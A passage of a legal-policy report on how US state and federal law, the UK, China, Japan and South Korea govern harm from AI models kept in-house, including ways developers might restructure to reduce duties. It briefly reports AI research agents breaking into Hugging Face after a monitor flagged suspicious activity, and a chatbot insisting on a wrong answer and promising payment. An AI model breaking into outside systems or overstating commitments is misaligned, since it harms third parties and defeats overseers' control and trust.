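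Only attorneys general can recover these penalties, and none of the money goes to people harmed by an in-house model. But the three laws leave people's existing rights to sue intact. If a company publishes a precaution in its framework and then skips it, someone suing for negligence could show the framework to a jury as evidence of what the company itself considered careful.

### Washington looks mainly at releases

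The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would grant the most intrusive powers of any federal bill. The Department of Energy would run an evaluation programme and could require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights, which would reveal far more than California's summaries do.

Yet Kwon and Casper show how poorly the bill suits in-house models. The bill defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer" and prohibits noncompliant developers from deploying. That ban puts little pressure on a company that never planned to release its system. The department would also need to know that a developer had such a system before it could ask for the weights. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

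The White House has chosen a voluntary review. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a 30-day window for the government to examine frontier models before their release (The Next Web). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of the models' hacking abilities (Mondaq, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*). Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. The companies that attended a White House meeting about the framework agreed to it (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

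Some secrecy is justified. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed tests of offensive hacking could help malicious actors improve their own systems. It adds that keeping the whole process secret stops outsiders from judging whether officials apply the rules consistently. As of mid-August, the administration had not said when testing would begin. For in-house use, the review's timing is a bigger limitation than the secrecy. A review in the last month before release may come long after the developer's staff began using the model, and a model with no release date may never be reviewed.

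### Whether federal law will override the states

Federal law could override, or preempt, the state laws before anyone learns how well they work. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to preempt state AI laws.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That restriction could easily cover a state duty to report on models still inside the company.

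Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and override state AI laws. The power to block releases plainly would not cover internal use, but nobody outside the talks could tell whether the duty of care would, because the negotiators had not published a text.

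Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026, so the three state laws stand. If Congress replaced them with a law that applied only when a model is released, the government would gain power over commercial models but lose most of the information it can now get about models used in-house.

### Kwon and Casper's three gaps, tested against the statutes

Kwon and Casper surveyed frontier AI laws as they stood in January 2026, before New York's final amendment and the Illinois law. They found three gaps in how regulators oversee internal deployment, some of which have since narrowed.

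The first is unclear scope. In the California and New York laws, the word "extensively" appears in only one item of the framework, on reviewing risks before a decision to use a model widely. The summaries, the incident reports and the framework's separate item on internal risks apply to internal use of any extent. Kwon and Casper's main complaint about these laws is that neither defines "extensively", but they overstate the problem by treating the word as the threshold for regulating internal use.

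A more serious problem is that the summary provision requires developers to send a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, but doesn't require them to carry out an assessment or define what it should examine. A developer has to follow the approach in its framework, but it writes the framework itself. The revenue threshold is another gap, which Kwon and Casper do not discuss.

They do criticise New York's geographic limit. The RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The limit will rarely help a developer with customers in New York, but it could exempt a model that only the developer's staff in California use. If engineers in a Manhattan office also used the model, it would presumably be operating partly in New York.

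The second gap is that regulators assess a system at fixed points while the developer keeps changing it. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools through February. By March it may be far more capable, though no single change was large enough to require disclosure under the company's own criteria.

Quarterly filing still leaves a long delay. If a developer filed at the end of each quarter and had a summer like OpenAI's in 2026, it would file on 30 June, three days after a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and staff let the test continue. Its next summary would be due on 30 September, more than two months after its models had broken into another company. New York could reduce the delay by refusing a slower schedule or writing new rules. The Illinois audit is annual, so it is better suited to finding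 bad habits than to catching a fast change.

The third gap is that regulators lack information and cannot check what they receive. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem, in which an agency must know about a system before it can establish its authority to ask about it. This seems less troubling for the best-known developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which the laws clearly cover. It is a real problem for little-known laboratories, and New York's registration rule will help only if they register.

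For the best-known developers, the harder task for officials is finding out which models exist and what they can do. Neither the registration rules nor the summary rules clearly require developers to identify each model. Kwon and Casper found that nobody independently verifies the summaries, and this is still true in California. New York could change this through its rules, and Illinois will partly change it in 2028.

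California's law requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers but does not expressly require it to review the internal-use summaries. The summaries are also not among the documents that the law expressly allows Cal OES to share with the legislature or the federal government. New York's office may send the summaries it receives to other public bodies, and Narayan proposes that states share such reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing would let officials notice if a developer told two states different things about the same model.

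### What California knows so far

Cal OES's page on SB 53, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. The page does not include the number of either that the agency has received, and there appears to be no public count nearly a year after the law took effect.

Cal OES's first annual report is due from 1 January 2027. It will contain anonymised, combined information about incidents, but the law does not require it to cover the internal-use summaries. The attorney general will report separately on whistleblowers' disclosures. The first Cal OES report may be very brief if the office has received only one or two incident reports, because even a careful summary might reveal which company was involved.

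*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is the most detailed plan for putting SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check what the companies say. The paper recommends that California strengthen the organisations that can evaluate models, ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also identifies choices that officials must make early, including how much detail to expect in frameworks and how to sort incident reports.

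People who know the subject from several sides wrote the plan, and one has since joined Cal OES and another Anthropic. But the plan describes a more balanced bargain than the statute provides. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to inspect a developer, test an unreleased model or demand the data behind a summary. The attorney general can sue over a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and can subpoena records, as Rob Bonta did after the Hugging Face break-in. These powers allow some verification, but officials are unlikely to use them until something has already made them suspicious.

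### Evidence first, or inspection first

Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but people may be hurt if they wait. SB 53 asks companies to produce evidence that can inform later laws. A detailed rule written in 2025 might have required tests that were useless by late 2026, whereas a developer can revise its framework whenever its models change.

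Confidential summaries also have a security advantage, because a full account of what an unreleased model can do and where its safeguards are weak would interest thieves and foreign governments. Kwon and Casper accept that developers have legitimate secrets and that an overly broad rule could burden useful research.

Kwon and Casper object that a regulator reading these summaries must take the company's description at face value. A developer may honestly misjudge its own model, as OpenAI's staff did when they let the June test continue, and would include the mistake in its summary. The ban on false statements would not help, because it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Kwon and Casper argue that confidentiality rules for banks, nuclear plants and drug companies, which also have secrets, let regulators check claims without publishing them.

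The objection is stronger than the defence, at least for in-house models. Starting with evidence is sensible when so much is uncertain, but the evidence has to be reliable. For an unreleased model, the developer's summary may be the only account the state has. An official or auditor could check that summary against the records behind it without California having to decide in advance which tests a developer must run.

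Illinois will be the first state to try something close to this, though its auditors will check compliance with the developer's own framework. The first audit reports are unlikely before 2028, and Congress could override the law before then.

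## How the United Kingdom, China, Japan and South Korea draw the lines

Someone harmed by a hosted chatbot in the United Kingdom, China, Japan or South Korea would probably have to prove that its developer was careless. None of these countries has adopted the EU's rule that hosted software is a product, and none has a rule on in-house models as explicit as California's. The United Kingdom is the closest to changing its position, because in October its official law reform body proposed treating software as a product.

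### The United Kingdom: the same chatbot in a toy and a browser

In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, and it defines a product as "any goods or electricity". The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes non-binding statements on English law and new technology, reads this as covering only tangible products. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the taskforce concluded in its final statement on AI, from July 2026, that the Act does not cover standalone software or most chatbots. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* gives robots as an example of what the Act covers.

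In the English contract case *St Albans v ICL* (1996), the judge Sir Iain Glidewell drew a similar line. He thought that a disk carrying a program would be goods but the program itself would not. A faulty program had led a council to overestimate its number of taxpayers and set its local tax too low. The supplier's employee had loaded the program without selling the council a disk, so on this view the council had bought no goods. The council still won its case under the contract.

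If a chatbot in a talking teddy bear tells a child that button batteries are safe to swallow, and the child swallows one, the parents can sue the bear's maker without proving negligence. The maker might argue that bad advice is not a defect in the bear, but it is hard to call a toy safe when it gives children dangerous advice. If the child reads the same advice from the same chatbot on a website, the parents have to prove negligence.

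The bear's maker could be strictly liable even if another company runs the chatbot on remote servers. The chatbot's developer probably wouldn't be, because it has supplied no goods. The maker would have to recover its losses from the developer under their contract, which may cap the developer's liability at a year's fees.

British safety regulation has the same gap. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers set safety rules for products, but defines a product as a "tangible item" that results from a method of production. Ministers could therefore regulate the bear, apparently including its software, but not the website. MPs and peers called this autumn for chatbots to be checked as products are, which would need a wider definition or a separate law.

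The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found the existing law "patchy and confused", with no single body co-ordinating AI regulation (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). It also concluded that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. The contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI offer businesses support that criticism.

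### Negligence in Britain, with or without a customer

The taskforce expects contract and negligence law to deal with most harm from AI. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce rules out vicarious liability for what an AI tool does. But a hospital cannot delegate its duty to treat patients safely, so it would probably be liable if AI-repaired code caused a patient to get the wrong dose, even if it had chosen and tested the tool carefully.

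The patient would find it harder to sue the developer. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that providing software updates could help establish a developer's duty of care, and that a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger".

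The idea of a source of danger could help people harmed by in-house AI, because it requires no sale or contract. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise escaped from their supervisors at night and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because its officers were in charge of the offenders and could foresee damage to nearby boats. A claimant could compare those officers to a developer's staff whose AI agents escape from a test.

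Purely financial losses remain hard to recover. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered £368 for the metal that the power cut damaged in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from four more melts that the power cut prevented. The online shop in the payment-network example would probably recover nothing either.

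Britain has no general AI statute, but some older laws cover in-house use. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people they don't employ from health and safety risks their business creates, as far as is reasonably practicable. Inspectors can act before anyone is hurt. The duty would plausibly apply to the delivery carts in the Munich example if a British company ran them, but not to an agent that only copies data.

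### What the Law Commission would change

The Law Commission called the Consumer Protection Act 1987 "no longer fit for purpose" in its terms of reference, *Product Liability* (2025). It published proposals on 8 October 2026, which are set out on its *Product liability* page. They would define a product to include AI systems, however the supplier delivers them, and the design features of social media platforms.

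Claimants could also recover for destroyed or corrupted data, and for damage to property they used both privately and for work. If evidence was exceptionally hard to obtain, a court could presume a defect unless the defendant disproved it.

The Law Commission's proposals seem to offer much less to people harmed by in-house AI. The 1987 Act gives a producer a defence if it never supplied the product to anyone else. The Commission would broaden "supply" to include digital delivery but keep the existing defences with some updates. A company that only used its own system could therefore still rely on the defence, whereas the EU's own-use rule would probably make it liable.

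The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the final report is due late that year, so a new law is unlikely before 2028. The law in Northern Ireland may change sooner, because the law firm CMS expects the new EU directive to apply there. If it does, a chatbot used in a browser could count as a product in Northern Ireland but not in England.

*UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government also plans to consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches. That plan concerns companies whose insecure products let attackers in. In an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, the developer's own AI is the attacker, so a law limited to insecure products might not cover it.

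### China: a chatbot's promise to pay

In June 2025, a man named Liang asked a chatbot about universities for his sibling's application. It gave the wrong location for a campus and insisted that it was right. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*, the chatbot then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, or about $1,400.

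The court dismissed the claim and neither side appealed. The court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment was in force, although Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the dismissal to January 2026. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons explain the court's reasoning in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026).

The chatbot's promise did not bind the developer, because an AI system cannot make a legal commitment and nothing showed that the developer had used it to make one. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, customers had a better reason to rely on the chatbot, because it was an airline's chatbot describing the airline's own fares, so the two rulings conflict less than they seem to. A Chinese airline whose chatbot misinformed customers about its fares might also lose.

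The court also held that generative AI is a service, so Liang had to prove fault under Article 1165 of China's Civil Code. It rejected strict liability on the grounds that generative AI has no standardised, stable quality that anyone can inspect, and that strict liability would burden developers and hold back innovation.

The argument about quality is weak. Traynor treated the buyer's inability to inspect a product as a reason for strict liability, and it is odd to protect a developer because its system behaves unpredictably. The worry about innovation is a more honest basis for the decision, though relying on it is a policy choice that does not follow from the definition of a product.

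To decide fault, the court looked at what the developer had done to prevent errors. A developer must warn users about the system's limits and use the technical safeguards common in the industry, but does not have to guarantee accurate answers. Stricter duties apply to illegal content, and to services for healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship. A Chinese family in Megan Garcia's position could therefore argue that the developer owed more than ordinary care.

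The ruling does not bind other Chinese courts, so it is a precedent only in a loose sense, though Sixth Tone describes it as one. Liang had also suffered no actual harm, so the case is little guide to what would happen after an injury.

Developers can still be liable under fault-based law when their products harm other companies. Another Hangzhou court ordered two generative AI providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for unfair competition after they used AI to mass-produce fake endorsements on the platform (Jiang, 2026, *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*).

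China's main rules on generative AI mostly leave out in-house use. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Article 2 excludes companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The chatbot developer in the Hangzhou case had completed the required security filings, which helped it show that it had taken care. The Measures don't require these filings from a company that keeps its model in-house.

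China's trial rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, can apply even if an AI system is never released, because the review takes place before a project starts and while it runs. The rules cover research and development in AI as well as in medicine. They require extra expert review for some types of project, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where people's safety or health is at risk. A coding model might not fall into any of the types that need extra review.

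### Japan: a product has to change hands

Japan's Product Liability Act covers only manufactured or processed movable things. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) concludes that the Act doesn't apply to AI or other software, though it can apply to a robot that contains AI. The Act also requires that the manufacturer voluntarily transferred possession of the product. If the Munich company's carts were in Osaka, an injured pedestrian would have no product liability claim against the company, because it built the carts and kept them for itself.

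Japan's definition of a product could change. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that the country's Consumer Affairs Agency has been studying what the new EU directive could mean for the Japanese Act.

Until then, most claims over software depend on Article 709 of the Civil Code, which requires the claimant to prove negligence by showing that the defendant could have foreseen the harm and failed in a duty to avoid it. METI distinguishes AI that assists a person's judgment from AI that replaces it. A developer of assistive AI will seldom be liable to third parties, because the user is supposed to check the output before acting on it.

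METI supports this with a 2018 Fukushima District Court decision. A driver followed a car navigation system onto a narrow road, where overgrown trees scratched the car. The court rejected the claim against the system's makers, partly because a navigation system can't show the current state of every road and the driver could see the trees.

A hospital whose programmers review an AI's repairs before installing them is in much the same position as that driver, so a patient would probably have a better claim against the hospital than against the developer. But a driver can avoid visible branches more easily than programmers can catch a subtle mistake in thousands of lines of code. METI accepts that a supplier may still be liable if it failed to explain something users needed to know, or left out safeguards against a serious and foreseeable risk.

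When AI replaces a person's judgment, there may be no human decision at the time of the accident for a court to assess. METI therefore expects the developer's duties to differ, and treats its own voluntary AI Guidelines for Business as useful evidence of what care requires. A developer that followed them would have a better defence, though not a complete one. Courts are free to disagree with the guidance, which does not cover open-source AI or the common case where the developer, provider and business user are three separate companies.

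Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is unusual in clearly covering in-house use. Its duties apply to businesses that use AI in their own activities as well as to those that sell it. But the Act only requires companies to cooperate with government policy and sets no fines for refusing. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice, which might reveal an in-house system if the company chose to answer.

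### South Korea: a comprehensive AI law with a narrow entrance

South Korea's Product Liability Act defines a product much as Japan's does, as a manufactured or processed movable, including one built into something else. Software on its own therefore probably falls outside the Act, although no leading decision on AI appears to have settled the point. A claim over a hosted chatbot would normally require proof of fault under Article 750 of the Civil Act. A claim over a robot would be much easier, because the court can presume a defect if the harm occurred in normal use, came from a cause under the manufacturer's exclusive control, and would not usually happen without a defect.

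South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that it sets requirements for transparency and high-risk AI, and also applies to companies outside the country. If a system was trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold of the same order as the one in California's law, companies must manage its risks throughout its life and report the results to the science ministry.

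Whether the risk duties cover in-house use depends on the definition of an AI business. The Act covers those who "develop and provide" AI, and those who use such AI to provide products or services. A laboratory that has never provided AI to anyone seems to fall outside this definition. A company that sells one model and keeps a stronger one in-house is an AI business, so the ministry could argue that the risk duties apply to both models. The company could reply that the Act concerns only the AI it provides. The phrase "throughout the system's life" supports the ministry, because a system's life begins before its release, but this argument is weaker for a system that will never be released.

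Little enforcement has tested this so far. The US government's International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reports that the ministry has also begun an early review of the Act, in which it could clarify whether the Act covers in-house systems.

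### How the four compare, and where a foreign developer could face a claim

| | Is hosted AI a product? | What a claimant must usually prove | Does an AI rule cover in-house use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Probably not, though a reform proposal would include it | Negligence or breach of contract | No general AI statute |
| China | No, according to the Hangzhou court | Fault | Mostly not, though ethics review can cover research |
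| Japan | No | Negligence | Yes, but without penalties |
| South Korea | Probably not | Fault | Unclear if the company also sells AI; probably not if it never has |

The four countries give similar answers on liability, but China's would be harder to change. In Britain, Japan and South Korea, the obstacle to strict liability is an old definition of goods or movables, which a legislature could amend in a sentence. In China, the Hangzhou court also gave reasons why strict liability would be wrong for generative AI, so officials or other judges would have to reject its policy reasons as well as its definition.

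A developer could be sued in any of the four countries without having an office there. English courts can hear a negligence claim against a foreign company over damage suffered in England, though the claimant usually needs permission to serve the papers abroad. Chinese courts can hear claims over harm that occurs in China. Japan and South Korea have similar rules, with an exception where the defendant could not have foreseen harm in that country.

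These rules don't require a sale or any local use of the system. If a research agent in California broke into a server in Osaka, the server's owner could probably sue the developer in Japan, even though the EU's directive might not cover the same attack on a server in Paris. The owner would have to prove negligence and, if the developer had no assets in Japan, ask an American court to enforce the judgment.

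People injured by a physical product made abroad can often sue a company in their own country. Britain, Japan and South Korea all hold commercial importers liable for defective products, so parents in Leeds could sue whoever imported the talking bear. An AI service used through a foreign website has no importer to sue. South Korea requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative if, for example, they have at least a million daily users there, but the representative deals with the ministry and does not compensate victims. In Britain, the Law Commission would go further by adding UK authorised representatives to those an injured person may be able to sue.

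## How a developer could restructure to reduce its duties

The table again uses the example of the model that repairs software, this time with a mistake in its work that has injured a hospital patient and closed a ward. In the in-house version, the model caused this harm by disrupting a network that the hospital also used.

| Form | Patient's claim in the US | Patient's claim in the EU | What claimants can recover | What regulators see |
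|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Installed software | Probably strict liability, as well as negligence | Strict liability | Patient: the injury. Hospital: up to the contract's cap | A release, and copies that customers can test |
| (b) Hosted software | Strict liability if the court calls it a product, otherwise negligence | Strict liability | Same as (a) | A release, complaints and outside testing |
| (c) Finished-work service | Negligence | Strict liability if the repaired code counts as a product, otherwise usually fault | Patient: the injury. Hospital: up to the cap it negotiated | The result, and little about the model |
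| (d) In-house deployment | Negligence | Strict liability if the first use was in the Union | Patient: the injury. Hospital: probably nothing for lost income | Mainly the largest developers' own summaries |
| (e) Downloadable weights | Negligence, with strict liability uncertain for a free copy | Strict liability if the release was commercial | Patient: the injury. Hospital: probably nothing, since free licences usually disclaim liability | The weights, but not who is running them |

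A careless developer can be liable to the patient under every form. The form affects how much the patient has to prove, whether the hospital recovers anything, and how likely the patient or the hospital is to find out what went wrong.

### What a change of form is worth

A developer's expected liability is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance that someone traces the harm to the developer, the chance that a claim then succeeds, and the sum recoverable. The figures below are invented and assume an injury valued at $10 million.

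| Invented figures | Hosted software | Finished-work service | In-house deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm in a year | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that someone traces it | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that the claim succeeds | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Sum recoverable | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected liability | $80,000 | $48,000 | $6,000 |

This developer's expected liability is about 13 times as high when it hosts the software as when it uses it in-house. Most of the difference arises because harm from hosted software is eight times as likely to be traced. The legal standard matters much less, since it makes a claim over hosted software less than twice as likely to succeed.

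In-house use may also be more dangerous. Kwon and Casper point out that developers often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. If weaker safeguards made harm five times as likely, expected liability for in-house use would rise to $30,000. The developer would then cause five times as much harm on average as a hosting company but pay less than half as much in liability.

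The result changes if the $10 million is the hospital's lost income. A $240,000 cap reduces the expected liability for hosted software from $80,000 to $1,920, making the cap the most important factor in the calculation. In-house use has no contract and so no cap, but courts rarely award damages to outsiders for purely financial loss. If that reduced a claim's chance of success to 2%, the expected liability would be $400.

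Developers will not necessarily withdraw their services because of liability. A hospital that pays $240,000 a year and adds $80,000 in expected liability is worth keeping as a customer unless serving it is very expensive. Liability is more likely to make a developer withdraw a model that is already worth more in-house than offered to customers. The calculation leaves out legal fees, insurance premiums and the customers a developer loses after a public accident. Like liability, these losses and expenses arise mostly from products and services, which outsiders can see.

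Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that AI rules should not favour one way of organising the business over another, unless a goal such as accountability justifies it. The present law does badly by that standard. On the invented figures, a hosting developer bears 40% of the expected harm and an in-house developer 3%, whereas accountability would justify the in-house developer bearing the larger share.

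### Selling access, or only the results

Moving from installed to hosted software might spare an American developer strict liability if the judge regards hosted software as a service. The move would not affect a negligence claim, and it would not avoid strict liability in Europe, where the Product Liability Directive covers both installed and hosted software. The developer could also lose the defence that the defect arose after the sale, because a host stays in control of the software throughout. A host also keeps logs, which a claimant can demand in court.

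Developers also have good commercial reasons to host their models. Hosting keeps the weights away from customers who might copy them, and it brings in regular fees. Choosing to host is therefore not evidence that a developer wanted to reduce its legal duties.

Selling finished work is a more effective way to avoid duties, at least in California. It probably does not count as deployment under SB 53, so a developer could earn money from its strongest model this way for years without publishing a transparency report. A large developer would still have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use and reports of critical incidents.

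The same arrangement would probably fail in Europe. The European Commission accepts that using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for third parties. Here, the service consists entirely of the model's work.

A hospital that buys a repaired program expects it to work, so the developer has to do the checking that the hospital would accept if it bought access to a model. A large client will also want a higher liability cap than the standard terms offer. The developer would give up the software firms that now pay for its API and start competing with them for clients.

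### Keeping the strongest model back

A developer that never releases a model avoids American strict liability, claims by customers and every duty that starts with a release. It still has to take reasonable care. If it is large enough, it must also follow its published framework and report to the state, and Europe's rules on developers using their own AI may apply.

Kwon and Casper note that one assessed internal system may lead to several variants that then develop separately. A developer could keep a stronger variant for its own engineers while releasing a weaker one and publishing a report on it. The report would not have to cover the stronger variant.

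Kwon and Casper predict that companies "will structure their activities to preserve those advantages under regulatory constraints". They infer this from incentives and do not document a company doing it. Stix and colleagues describe the incentives in more detail. A developer can use its best model to automate the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, without competitors or outside overseers seeing it.

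Lost revenue is the main deterrent to keeping a model in-house, since the model then benefits its developer only by cutting costs or speeding up work. But the better a model is at AI research, the more it is worth to its own developer, so the deterrent is weakest for the models that most worry safety researchers. A rival's release can restore some of the incentive to sell by drawing customers away.

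Insurers can also discourage a developer from restructuring to reduce its duties. To get liability cover, the developer has to answer questions about its operations, and it could lose the policy if it gives a misleading answer about in-house systems.

### Choosing a few partners

A developer that offers its model only to selected organisations avoids dealing directly with consumers, whose rights a contract often cannot remove. In China, this restriction could also exempt the service from the main rules on generative AI, which apply only to services for the public.

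Limiting access to a few customers does less to reduce a developer's duties under SB 53 and EU law. SB 53 sets no minimum number of customers, so giving even one third party access counts as deployment unless that party is mainly helping to develop or evaluate the model. A bank that uses the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems is plainly using it for work, even if the developer describes the bank as an evaluator. In the EU, supplying the model to one company on the Union market is enough for the duties to apply.

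Having few customers also doesn't protect outsiders. If a partner maintains software that millions of people run, a bad repair can affect all of them. Large partners can demand better terms than ordinary customers get, so the developer may take on more contractual liability per customer, though it has far fewer customers.

### Calling the work research

The easiest change a developer could make is to label a system or model as scientific research. In the EU, this could take it outside the AI Act if research really is its sole purpose. California's duties on internal use apply whether or not the use is research, and a negligence claim would not depend on the label. Running an experiment with reduced safeguards might help a claimant show that the developer knew it was taking a risk.

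A developer can benefit from the label without intending to mislead anyone. Kwon and Casper explain that a model may pass gradually from experiment to something the company relies on, with no single moment that looks like deployment. Engineers might first try it on old code, then let it fix small bugs, and after six months be unable to meet their deadlines without it. Nobody would have a particular reason to change the label on any given day.

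Company records would often show how a model had been used. Code repositories can show which model wrote the code in a product, and usage logs show how many employees depend on the model. A chief executive who has publicly told investors that a model writes most of the company's code will also struggle to convince the AI Office that the model is only for research. But officials would first have to obtain the internal records, and a company that disputes whether the Act applies may also dispute their right to request them.

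### Splitting the company, or crossing a border

A developer could put its training work in one company and have a sister company use the model. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting affiliates' revenue towards its threshold. The split could even add a duty. If the sister company counts as a third party, giving it the model is deployment, and the developer would have to publish a report that it would not need to publish if it used the model itself.

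Splitting a business into separate companies is a more serious threat to compensation. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a taxi sued Carlton, a shareholder in ten taxi companies. Each company allegedly had two cabs and only the $10,000 of insurance the law required. New York's highest court held that dividing a business this way was not in itself fraud, and that the complaint as written gave no ground for making Carlton pay personally. An AI group could likewise put its riskiest tests in a subsidiary with few assets.

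Using a subsidiary to reduce liability has limits. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the US Supreme Court held that owning a subsidiary does not make a parent liable, but that a parent is liable for its own part in running the polluting facility. If the parent's engineers design a test and decide when to stop it, an injured person can accuse the parent itself of negligence. Advanced models also need costly computers and scarce specialists, so a subsidiary with few assets and staff would struggle to run one without relying on its parent.

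Moving use to another country may be more effective. An American developer that bars its Dublin office from using an unreleased model could avoid most of the AI Act's duties for that model, and probably the Product Liability Directive too. It would lose the work its Dublin staff could have done with the model. If those staff still received the model's output, the Act might cover the AI system that produced it, though not the model inside that system.

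EU law has stricter anti-avoidance rules in other fields. Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act forbids large platforms from splitting up their services to get below its thresholds. The AI Act has no equally general clause. EU courts can refuse to let a company rely on EU law abusively, but a company that simply keeps its model out of the EU is not obviously abusing that law. It could still face a negligence claim wherever the harm occurred.

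### Publishing the weights

Releasing a model's weights can reduce a developer's duties, as can keeping the model in-house. A developer that publishes a model without charge promises its users almost nothing and doesn't monitor what they do. The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

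If someone downloads the model, removes its safeguards and builds it into a product, that person may become the manufacturer of the altered version. The original developer could then argue that the defect did not exist when it published the weights.

Large commercial developers gain less than volunteers from releasing models openly. SB 53 treats publishing weights as deployment, and the Directive's exemption may not cover a company that gives away one model to sell other services. Meyers and colleagues note that the AI Act exempts suppliers of open-source components for high-risk systems from making written agreements about sharing information, but that this exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models.

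The developer also can no longer withdraw a dangerous model, so a court judging its care will look closely at what it knew at release. Anyone can examine the evidence, and any competitor can use the model without paying.

### Models that companies have held back

The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because it can find and exploit flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The stated purpose was to give defenders a head start. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) gives a similar reason for admitting only organisations on an approved list.

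Despite the restriction, Anthropic published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was its first for a model it was not making commercially available. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, less than three months after announcing the restriction, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and some biological uses. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, for which Anthropic planned to lift some of those safeguards.

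This sequence fits the stated motive well. A company trying to minimise its legal duties would be unlikely to publish 244 pages about a model it was not selling, or to release a public version so soon. Commercial motives, as distinct from avoiding legal duties, may have played a part, since early access appeals to large customers. The restriction probably spared Anthropic few duties, because the partners were third parties doing real security work.

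Restricting access to Mythos 5 did not prevent government intervention. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company had to make the model unavailable for a time. Anthropic later announced that export controls on the model had been lifted, and restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

Other developers have given safety reasons for withholding models. OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, citing possible malicious use. Google cited its safety policies when it declined to release LaMDA in 2021. The frontier AI laws did not exist yet, so neither company can have been avoiding them, though ordinary liability did exist. More recently, OpenAI kept in-house the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

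No public evidence shows that any of these companies withheld or restricted a model to avoid a legal duty. This is only mildly reassuring, because legal advice to do so would normally be confidential. In any case, people harmed by an unreleased model have the same trouble tracing the harm to it whether its developer withheld it out of caution, for profit or on legal advice.

### How American laboratory tests escaped review

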